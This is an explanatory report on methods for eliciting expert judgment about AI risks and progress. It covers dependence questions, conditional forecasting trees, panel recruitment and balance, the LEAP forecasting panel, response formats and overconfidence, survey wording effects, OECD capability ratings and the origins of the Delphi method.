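Ten quantities have 45 pairs, so organisers rarely ask experts about all of them. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those it directly influences, and experts answer questions only about the arrows. A vine links quantities in pairs, and experts then judge how further pairs relate once the quantities connecting them are known. Its conditional correlations can take any values between −1 and 1 without contradicting each other. Experts can also help draw the diagram. Burgman, Layman and French consider how to use expert judgment for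 this in *Eliciting model structures for multivariate probabilistic risk analysis*.

There is little evidence on which question works best. Werner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clemen, Fischer and Winkler asked business students about pairs such as height and weight. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy and among the worst for consistency. Asking directly for the correlation seems to have been the most accurate method, although the evidence isn't conclusive. Revie and colleagues separately compared five techniques, and the best one asked for quantiles of one quantity given an exact value of the other. The relationships tested were mostly everyday or familiar ones, so the results may not hold for AI risks.

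*Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts* (Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm, 2014) tested 14 graduate students and researchers on air pollution in Alabama. They received large data sets on power-station emissions and fine particles a week before the workshop. They then estimated seven correlations in each of two models, one based on real data and one that the organisers had altered.

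In one condition, participants estimated a rank correlation and then the ratios of other correlations to it. Their average error was 0.23 for the real model and 0.46 for the altered one. When participants estimated conditional probabilities instead, the average errors were 0.43 and 0.49. These errors are large on a scale from −1 to 1, given that the participants had seen the data.

The experiment also compared skill at dependence with skill at single quantities. The participant with by far the best statistical accuracy on single quantities did very badly on dependence, scoring about 0.9 in both tasks, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. Another participant had very poor statistical accuracy but came closest to the true correlations in one task, with a score of 0.13. Hanea and Nane cite this experiment and *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea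 and Morales Napoles, 2018) as evidence that the two skills are negatively related. But the experiment had only 14 participants, and one with fairly good accuracy on single quantities also did well on dependence, so a safer conclusion is that one skill doesn't guarantee the other. Organisers who plan to weight experts' answers about dependence should therefore test them on dependence.

### Conditional trees

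Conditional questions can also show which early events would be most informative about a distant outcome. Forecasters who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may have to wait decades to learn whether it happens. In a conditional tree, they propose events that could happen within a few years and estimate how much each would change their forecast.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of the catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid before 2030. She would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 24% if the attack happens and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. On average, learning whether the attack happened would move her estimate by 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points.

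A more shocking event may be less useful to track. If she gives it only a 1% chance of happening, it could raise her estimate to 60% and still have an average effect of just one point. After choosing the most informative event, forecasters can build the branches of the tree by repeating the exercise for later dates, once assuming that the event happened and once assuming that it didn't.

The ratings depend on people's predictions of how they would react to news, and those predictions may be wrong. Organisers can check them by asking for a new forecast once the date has passed.

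### Would it be better to ask for the total?

Critics of SaferAI's models have suggested showing cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system and then asking them directly how much damage it will cause. An expert who thinks about the total can account for gangs taking up a profitable crime, firms improving their defences, or a government stepping in once losses mount. A chain of narrow estimates leaves these out unless the modellers include them. The critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they probably disagree with the model, and a total calculated from their estimates of the parts won't show that disagreement.

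SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret even these in different ways. If asked for the total risk, experts might each picture a different scenario without anyone noticing. A decomposed model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. The researchers concede that multiplying the parts together could lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions. They have considered modelling the missing dependencies, but experts would then have to estimate more numbers, and might do so badly.

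SaferAI cites older research, including papers by O'Hagan in 1988 and Kleinmuntz and colleagues in 1996, which suggests that people give better answers when they work through the parts of a question than when they answer it directly. None of that research involved AI risk, and SaferAI has not compared the two approaches on its own models, mainly because experts' time is expensive.

The critics are probably right that a direct estimate contains information the current models miss. But a single total is a poor replacement for the model because it gives a reader little to check. Organisers can get both with little extra work by asking each expert for the total before showing her the parts, then having her estimate the parts and showing her the total they imply. If her direct estimate is $200 million and her parts multiply to $20 million, she can say what the model left out or which answer she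 wants to change.

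## Choosing and balancing the panel

Organisers can rarely measure directly how much useful knowledge someone has about the target question, so they rely on qualifications, job titles, publications and reputation. To find candidates, they search for published authors, ask known specialists to nominate others, or advertise an open call. A publication search overlooks engineers who don't publish, nominations tend to bring in colleagues of whoever was asked first, and an open call attracts people with spare time or strong opinions.

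How panel members are recruited may matter less than it seems. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found no clear difference in accuracy among those recruited through advertisements, conferences, recommendations or professional networks. Only seven people came through advertisements, though, so this is weak evidence about open calls.

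### How many experts are enough

The usual advice is to recruit between 4 and 20 people, and a simple calculation shows why more may not help much. Suppose each expert is typically off by 10 points, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of n experts is then typically off by:

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

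If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the panel's error falls from 10 points with one expert to 7.7 with five, 7.4 with ten and 7.2 with twenty. It never falls below 7.1, because the experts share the rest of the error. Five people with more varied backgrounds, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, would have an error of 6.0 points, lower than that of the twenty. Adding variety therefore usually helps more than adding experts, although organisers who want to compare groups still need a large panel.

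### Whether credentials predict accuracy

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether well-regarded experts give better answers. They ran six workshops with 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, ranging from novices to specialists with decades of experience. Participants briefly introduced themselves and privately rated how well they expected each person to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed them and answered again.

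Participants agreed closely about who the best experts were, and gave higher ratings to more experienced people. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. Each workshop had at most 25 people, too few to reliably detect a modest correlation. Across all six workshops, higher-rated people tended to be slightly more accurate, but the average correlation of about 0.18 would explain only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

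The group's average answers after discussion were about as accurate as the highest-rated member's answers, or more accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the group, because it uses that member's answers from before the discussion.

Other studies have mostly found similar results. On the Great Barrier Reef questions, affiliation, title, age and nationality made no clear difference, but people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether research findings would hold up if other scientists repeated the work. Education, publications and experience did not predict their accuracy. Numeracy scores and self-reported expertise in statistics predicted it moderately, although this analysis was exploratory.

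Specialists may also be too hopeful about their own subject. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports forecasts of the probability that repeat experiments would succeed. Forecasters gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts within their specialty, compared with 51% outside it. Their average error score was slightly worse within their specialty, at 0.61 against 0.52, but that gap could be due to chance.

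Credentials seem reasonable as an entry requirement, but organisers shouldn't use them to rank the people who meet it. None of these studies tested forecasts about AI.

### Conflicts of interest on AI questions

Organisers can ask candidates to declare their employers, funding, investments and public positions, and can publish the declarations with the results. They can also keep people with a direct financial stake off the panel but invite them to present evidence, much as SSHAC separates resource experts from evaluators.

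This is harder to do for AI, because nearly everyone who knows the subject has some reason to lean one way:

- Developers' staff know the systems best, including unreleased ones, but their income depends on the company. They might play down the risks or exaggerate what their products will soon do.
- People who study AI catastrophes have thought about them the most, but many chose the subject because it already worried them.
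- Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, may not understand the technology.

Worry about AI is no longer a good way to tell these groups apart. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Even superforecasters can have a stake in a question about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, criticised the institute's summary of their answers. The institute has since found that the best models are about level with the median superforecaster (*AI models have likely reached parity with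 superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

### Differences between groups

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part, and most groups responded at similar rates. Respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher estimates of them. Thinking about the risks may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about them more.

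Region has also made a large difference to forecasts. In the 2016 edition of the survey, researchers from Asia gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 30 years, while North Americans gave the same chance within 74 years. Timing can also matter a lot. The forecast date for this milestone moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so two panels questioned a year apart may disagree for reasons unrelated to their members.

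The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with specialists in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress on AI tests, superforecasters more than specialists (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). The two groups disagreed far more about human extinction.

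### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's largest project of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. The panel consists of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, who answer five or six questions a month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). LEAP is closer to a repeated survey than to a full elicitation, because its members write rationales but don't have a facilitated discussion before answering again.

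The organisers wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult. They looked for highly cited computer scientists and economists, people who had worked on leading AI models, and staff at policy institutes. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend others. The table shows how many people on the expanded recruitment lists completed at least one survey.

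| Field | People on the lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Experts receive $2,000 a year for completing every survey, plus prizes for accuracy. That is little money for a senior engineer at a leading developer, which may partly explain the low share of panelists from industry.

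The people who accepted differed from those invited in two important ways. Employees of top AI developers made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. People linked to Effective Altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI catastrophe, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents, under a broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety. The share of men was nearly the same in both groups, at 77% of the target group and 78% of respondents.

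The organisers corrected for these gaps by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and their main results barely changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can only correct for characteristics that the organisers recorded. If the developers' employees who took part think differently from those who refused, giving the participants more weight won't correct for that difference.

In the first three surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and use 7% of the country's electricity. The median member of the public expected 10% of working hours. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant, but experts within each field disagreed widely. A quarter of experts gave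 more than an 81% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%.

The organisers first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but they had asked the experts to predict what the panel would say in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a writer called titotal, pointed out the mistake. An expert could expect rapid progress and still doubt that the other panellists would recognise it. The institute changed its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

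By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than experts did on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence as an affordable system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all non-physical work. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the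 public.

### How the forecasts have turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared LEAP forecasts, including his own as a panellist, with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median expert: 75% by 2030; public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
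| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | All groups: below 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert: 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published a solution found by AI in September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
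| Share of work done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. His tally is informal and covers few questions. Most of the misses also have the same cause, which is that AI kept improving at the faster rate that began in 2024, so they are closer to one test of the groups than to five separate tests. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

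Forecasts in another survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

A better-balanced panel would not have fixed LEAP's largest miss, which was on FrontierMath. The median forecasts of experts and the public were both far too low, so no weighted average of the two could have reached 94%.

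### When the split decides the answer

Balance matters much more when a panel has two distant camps. For example, ten people might estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, with some saying 1%, the rest saying 20%, and nobody changing their mind.

| People at 1% : people at 20% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 7 : 3 | 6.7% | 1% |
| 6 : 4 | 8.6% | 1% |
| 5 : 5 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 4 : 6 | 12.4% | 20% |
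| 3 : 7 | 14.3% | 20% |

Each replacement moves the mean by 1.9 points. The median stays at 1% at first, then jumps to 20% when the organisers replace two people in the middle of the range. Using the median protects a panel's result against one extreme member, but here it makes the result depend almost entirely on which camp has the majority. An organiser who expects such a split should decide on the balance before recruiting and publish the reasons.

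### What to check in a published panel

A reader should first compare how many people were invited with how many accepted, preferably for each group. A low response rate is a problem if people with some views are more willing to take part than people with others.

Dropouts can have the same effect later. In LEAP, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey round than the first. If two people at 1% left the evenly split panel above, its mean would rise from 10.5% to 12.9% and its median to 20%, as if the group had become more worried. To avoid this problem when measuring how opinions had changed by spring 2026, LEAP's organisers compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times.

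If a report gives each subgroup's size and answers, readers can apply their own weights. For example, someone who thinks a panel has too many employees of AI developers can recalculate the average with less weight on their answers. However, if a subgroup has only two or three people, one unusual answer could account for most of the difference between that subgroup and the rest of the panel.

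## Asking for probabilities: response formats and how they change the answers

Organisers have to decide how experts will put their beliefs into numbers. The same expert can give quite different answers when asked for a range, for the chance that a value exceeds some limit, or for a probability distribution drawn on a grid. Psychologists have mostly studied these differences with questions whose answers they could check. On AI questions, researchers can often see that changing the format changed the answers a lot, but they can't yet tell which answers were more accurate.

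### Six formats for one quantity

Suppose the target question is how many days, on average, small firms in the European Union will take to restore their systems after ransomware attacks in 2027. The table shows how one expert might answer in six formats.

| Format | What the organisers ask | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantiles | Which values does the truth have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below? | 15, 30 and 60 days |
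| Fixed values | What is the chance that the truth is below 20, 30 and 45 days? | 17%, 50% and 83% |
| Bisection | Which value is the truth equally likely to be above or below? Where would you split each half again? | 30 days, then 23 and 40 |
| Chips in bins (roulette) | Place 20 chips on a grid with one column for every ten days. | 3 chips on 10–20 days, 7 on 20–30, 5 on 30–40, 3 on 40–50, 1 on 50–60 and 1 on 60–70 |
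| 100 points | Share 100 points among "under 20 days", "20 to 45" and "over 45". | 17, 66 and 17 |
| Four-step question | What are the lowest and highest realistic values, your best guess, and your confidence that the range contains the truth? | 20, 45, 30 and 70% |

These answers all describe roughly the same beliefs. Real experts are rarely this consistent.

Fixed quantiles probably require the most training, because the expert has to find a value to match a probability she seldom thinks about. Hanea and Nane describe two common mistakes. An expert estimating a very small percentage may give 0%, the lowest possible value, as her 5% quantile. She may also give the same value for two quantiles. Someone who answers 3, 3 and 10 has put a 45% chance on the truth being exactly 3, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity. If explaining the problem doesn't help, analysts usually change one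 number slightly so that the software will accept the answers.

With fixed values, the expert gives a probability for each number of days the organisers have chosen. Most people find it easier to judge a stated value than to produce one, but the values can act as hints. An expert who sees 20, 30 and 45 days may conclude that the organisers consider those numbers plausible, and she might think of longer delays if they asked about 60, 120 and 240.

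Bisection only requires the expert to judge when two possibilities are equally likely. But a poor first split affects every later one, and reaching a chance as small as 6% takes four splits in the same direction.

The roulette grid lets the expert see the shape of her beliefs and move chips until it looks right. With 20 chips, each is worth 5%, so she can't express a 1% chance of a disaster. Dividing 100 points among the categories allows finer answers and also works for categories with no natural order, such as the ways attackers get into a network. In both formats, the organisers' choice of categories can affect the result. Some people put something in every box, so splitting "over 45 days" into four boxes could raise the total for long delays.

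### Turning the answers into a distribution

The expert who gave 15, 30 and 60 days as her quantiles has put a 45% chance on the range from 30 to 60, but she hasn't said how that chance is distributed within it. Analysts using the classical model spread it evenly, so each of those days gets 1.5%. They usually set the ends of the distribution by extending the range of the panel's answers by 10% of its width in each direction. If she were the only expert, her distribution would run from 10.5 to 64.5 days.

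Another analyst might fit a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail. One such curve happens to pass through all three of her quantiles. It gives a 17% chance of more than 45 days, compared with 27.5% under the even spread, and about a 0.5% chance of more than 90 days, which the even spread rules out. For someone planning for rare disasters, the analyst's choice of curve could matter more than the expert's answers.

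When an expert gives more answers than a curve can match exactly, analysts usually choose the curve with the smallest total squared error. They should then tell her something the curve implies, such as the 17% chance of more than 45 days, and ask whether she agrees.

A "best guess" is also ambiguous. On the lognormal curve above, the most likely value (the mode) is about 25 days, the median is 30 and the mean is about 33, and she could reasonably give any of them. Murray and colleagues avoid this by asking for the mode and an interval. But if an expert gives her median by mistake, the fitted curve will peak about five days too late.

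### The four-step question

Hemming and colleagues recommend the four-step question for estimating quantities. The organisers ask for the lowest and highest values first, so that the expert considers how things could turn out unusually well or badly before she gives a best guess. The organisers use words such as "realistic" and "plausible" to discourage limits too wide to be useful. The expert then chooses her own confidence level, usually between 50% and 100%, because a figure below 50% would mean she thought the truth was more likely to lie outside her range than inside it.

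One expert may be 60% confident in her range and another 95%, so their ranges aren't directly comparable. Analysts therefore convert them to a common level, typically 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

For a best guess of 30, a range of 20 to 45 and 70% confidence, converting to 90% gives:

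30 − 10 × 90/70 = 17.1

30 + 15 × 90/70 = 49.3

The formula assumes that the range widens in direct proportion to confidence. Taken literally, it implies 100% confidence that the answer lies between 15.7 and 51.4 days. Most people consider values gradually less likely towards the extremes, with no sharp cutoff. If this expert's beliefs followed a bell curve on each side of her best guess, her 90% range would be about 14.1 to 53.8 days. The linear stretch therefore makes a cautious expert's range too narrow. It makes the range too wide for someone who starts at 95%, because it shrinks the range less than a bell curve would.

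Hemming and colleagues use the stretch mainly to draw comparable graphs for the panel's discussion, and experts can correct their converted ranges in the second round. If a converted range includes impossible values, such as a negative number of days, the analyst cuts it off at the limit. The format isn't designed to produce a full distribution, since the expert doesn't say what her best guess represents or how the remaining 30% divides between very short and very long delays. Analysts who want a distribution have to assume both, and should tell the experts what they assumed.

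When experts estimate the probability of a single event, the organisers ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates. They drop the confidence question because many people find it hard to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

### Which formats reduce overconfidence

The four-step question grew out of research on ranges that are too narrow. Soll and Klayman asked some people for a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. They asked others for two separate values, one that the answer had a 90% chance of exceeding and one that it had a 90% chance of falling below. Both versions define an 80% range, but people were less overconfident when they thought about each end separately. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight. Soll and Klayman also found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

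*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of working experts. In the first two, 21 and then 24 epidemiologists and public health specialists answered questions about rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists answered questions about marine invertebrates. Across the studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time. That was better than in most earlier research, but the earlier studies used different people and questions.

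The last two studies also compared the four-step question with a three-point version, in which the organisers set the confidence level in advance. Letting experts choose their own level reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for the format in the Great Barrier Reef study. Before discussion, the typical participant's range, converted to 80% confidence, contained the truth 69% of the time. The figure was 81% for women and 61% for men, although women's ranges were also somewhat wider. The study had no group using a different format, so we can't tell from it how much the four steps helped.

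People seem to judge a range better than they produce one. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people estimated the chance that a given range contained the answer. Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges they were, for example, 90% sure of, and then how often those ranges would be right. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%. Budescu and Du found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. These results support letting experts choose a moderate confidence level, although the analyst must then extrapolate to the tails.

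The evidence on bins is more mixed. In his doctoral dissertation, Haran had the same people answer by spreading probability over bins, by giving 90% ranges, and by giving 5% and 95% quantiles. The ranges he derived from the bins contained the truth significantly more often than those from the other two formats. The bins still did better when he changed their number and the span they covered.

Hu and Simmons suspected that differences in method had distorted earlier comparisons of this kind. In ten studies, they asked people to predict sports results or other participants' preferences and to say how confident they were in each prediction. Filling in a full distribution first usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Haran measured whether ranges contained the truth, while Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a single prediction, so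 both results could be right. An organiser who wants a range has some reason to use bins, but shouldn't expect them to reduce experts' overconfidence in general.

Soll, Palley and colleagues offer an explanation for why bins don't solve the problem in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. An expert who is asked how recovery times vary from firm to firm might describe the amount of variation quite well, but be unsure whether the typical firm takes 20 days or 50. She should then spread her probability more widely than the variation between firms. In four experiments, people knew that they lacked this kind of information but didn't widen their distributions enough.

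In a less familiar method, a computer asks people to make a series of choices instead of direct estimates, then works out which values are consistent with their answers. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* compares this tool with eight direct formats in four experiments, one of them on forecasting. The tool greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. The better guesses matter because very wide ranges can contain the true value more often without being useful to a planner.

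Analysts could instead keep the format and widen every range by a fixed amount afterwards. In a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says that no mathematical correction will work consistently, but that some psychological methods might help a lot. He adds that he doesn't know this research well, but his view fits the evidence that overconfidence varies between people and formats. A correction based on one panel might therefore be badly wrong for another.

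### Order, anchors and practice

The advice to ask for a range before a best guess has weaker support than the advice to let experts choose their own confidence level. Psychologists tested the order in three online experiments, with 550 Canadian and American adults in the final samples. They randomly assigned people to give their best guess first or last. The order did not significantly affect the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often they contained the true value. After conversion to an 80% confidence level, the ranges contained the true value between 62% and 67% of the time.

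When the researchers pooled the three experiments, asking for the range first made best guesses slightly more accurate, by about 0.29 standard deviations, but two of the three showed no significant effect on their own. The participants were members of the public answering questions about percentages, and the researchers excluded many who gave inconsistent answers or failed attention checks, so experts might respond differently. In an earlier experiment, reported in Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), writing down a best guess before the range reduced overconfidence. Asking for the range first therefore seems harmless but probably won't help much.

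An irrelevant number can act as an anchor and have a much larger effect on answers. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Organisers of a real elicitation face a harder choice, because the background data they might show experts are usually relevant. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding the data back until after the first round, so that experts start from their own reasoning and sources. In NUREG-1150, the experts heard days of presentations before they gave any numbers. Holding data back keeps the experts from anchoring on the same figures, but it can produce first answers that they would not defend after reading the evidence. It makes more sense when the experts already know the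 literature and will be able to revise their answers.

Practice with feedback seems to reduce overconfidence but doesn't cure it. In early experiments by Alpert and Raiffa, people gave ranges they were supposedly 98% sure of, and roughly 40% of the correct answers fell outside them. After people saw their results and tried again with new questions, they missed roughly 20%, still about ten times as many as they should have. Hemming and colleagues suggest practising on questions that resolve quickly, such as the weather or share prices. They also advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, because tired experts are likely to answer carelessly.

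### How wording moved AI forecasts

The large surveys of AI researchers include one of the clearest examples of a wording effect. The organisers asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the years by which respondents collectively gave each milestone a 50% chance, according to Sandkühler and colleagues.

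| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

All three surveys are several years old, so they are weak evidence of what researchers expect today. The gap between the columns is still informative. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The two groups' answers can't both reflect a consistent view of the future.

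In each survey, the gap is also larger than any change in either date between surveys. The biggest change was 48 years, in the date for every occupation between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for every task moved less. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that among researchers who took part in both 2016 and 2019, the 50% date for machines doing every task moved by 14 years, from 2062 to 2076.

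Respondents may have taken "every task" to mean the kind of problem that AI researchers work on, while "every occupation" may have made them think of surgeons, plumbers and judges. The occupations question also followed several questions about particular jobs, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. The surveys can't separate these explanations, and because neither milestone has a known date, we can't tell which wording produced better forecasts. A reader who sees only the 2047 figure will get a very different impression of the field from one who sees only 2116.

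The effect was much smaller for early dates. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that it could do every occupation by 2037. They disagreed most about the distant future, for which they had the least evidence.

The surveys also compared fixed years with fixed probabilities. Some respondents were given fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and named the years by which a milestone would have that chance of happening. Others were given a fixed number of years and estimated the chance that it would happen within that time. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the 2016 survey divided its participants equally between the two versions. Sandkühler and colleagues found in 2023, as earlier surveys had, that people who were given fixed years made later forecasts.

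The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers, whichever version of the question they had received, and averaged the curves. This stops the published date from depending on a single version, but the average is more accurate only if the two versions err in opposite directions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its results for tasks and occupations separately, which is more informative than one combined date.

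### Very small probabilities

Response format can matter even more for very unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute tested different ways of asking the public about the chance of human extinction, and typical estimates varied by orders of magnitude. People gave far higher answers when asked for a percentage than when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, and shown the odds of familiar rare events for comparison.

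Part of the reason may be the scale itself. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still write 1% because it feels like the smallest sensible percentage. On a scale of odds, she can easily choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The listed events can help her see what such small numbers mean, but they can also act as anchors, since a list that includes being struck by lightning encourages much smaller answers than one that includes being injured in a car crash.

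Nobody can check which format gave the more accurate estimate of extinction risk. Organisers could test both formats on rare events with known frequencies and see which produces smaller errors. But a format that helps people estimate the risk of a plane crash might not help them with an event that has never happened. Until there is better evidence, organisers who ask about very small risks should randomly assign respondents to at least two formats and publish the results for each. If the answers differ a thousandfold, decision makers shouldn't rely on any of them.

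### Asking computer scientists what AI can do

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, spent several years trying to improve the questions it used to compare AI with human workers. It began by asking computer scientists which questions in its adult skills test an AI system could answer. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the method changed.

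In the 2016 pilot, the experts met for two days and answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" for each of 113 test questions. They had to assume a team had one year and $1 million to prepare a system using existing techniques. When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, experts interpreted the task in different ways. Some considered whether a system could answer those particular questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a broader skill, which is much harder to build. Some also thought the $1 million budget was unrealistic.

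The OECD made several changes in later rounds:

- A briefing document explained what each test measured, what made its questions difficult and how the OECD scored them, and included examples.
- For a school science test, experts first described one AI system that could take the whole test, then rated that system on each question.
- The instructions no longer mentioned a fixed budget.
- Experts rated how confident they were that their system could do the task, with a "Don't know" option, and explained their answers.

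The confidence scale gave more detail than "Yes" or "No", but its answers could be ambiguous. An expert who answers 50% might mean that the system would succeed half the time, or that she doesn't know whether it could do the task at all. Her written reasons may be the only way to tell which she means.

Comments from the experts suggested that they understood the revised task better. Compared with the 2016 pilot, agreement rose on literacy questions but not on numeracy questions, and the ratings still varied considerably. AI systems had become much better at reading by 2021, so experts may have agreed more on literacy because the answers were more obvious, not because of the new wording. Agreement also does not show that the ratings were accurate.

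In the OECD's 2021 exercise, the experts' ratings on numeracy differed widely, but their comments and the meeting showed that they largely agreed about what AI systems could do. Much of the apparent disagreement arose because they interpreted the task differently and knew about different recent results. The OECD invited them to change their ratings after the meeting, but none did, so the final numbers didn't reflect what they had learned from each other.

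The OECD concluded that expert ratings were too costly to repeat regularly and still too inconsistent to be its main measure of AI ability. The experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their answers, so the OECD began to use those results directly. It now relies on experts mainly to choose and interpret the benchmarks, and would still ask for their judgment on skills that no benchmark covers.

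## Running a Delphi study, and what a 272-expert Delphi found on AI risks

The OECD let its experts revise their ratings after the meeting, but none did. In a Delphi study, experts give a second round of answers as part of the procedure.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran the first Delphi at RAND in the early 1950s. They asked how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time, according to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The highest answer fell from 100 times the lowest to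 about twice the lowest, but nobody knows whether the narrower range contained the right number.

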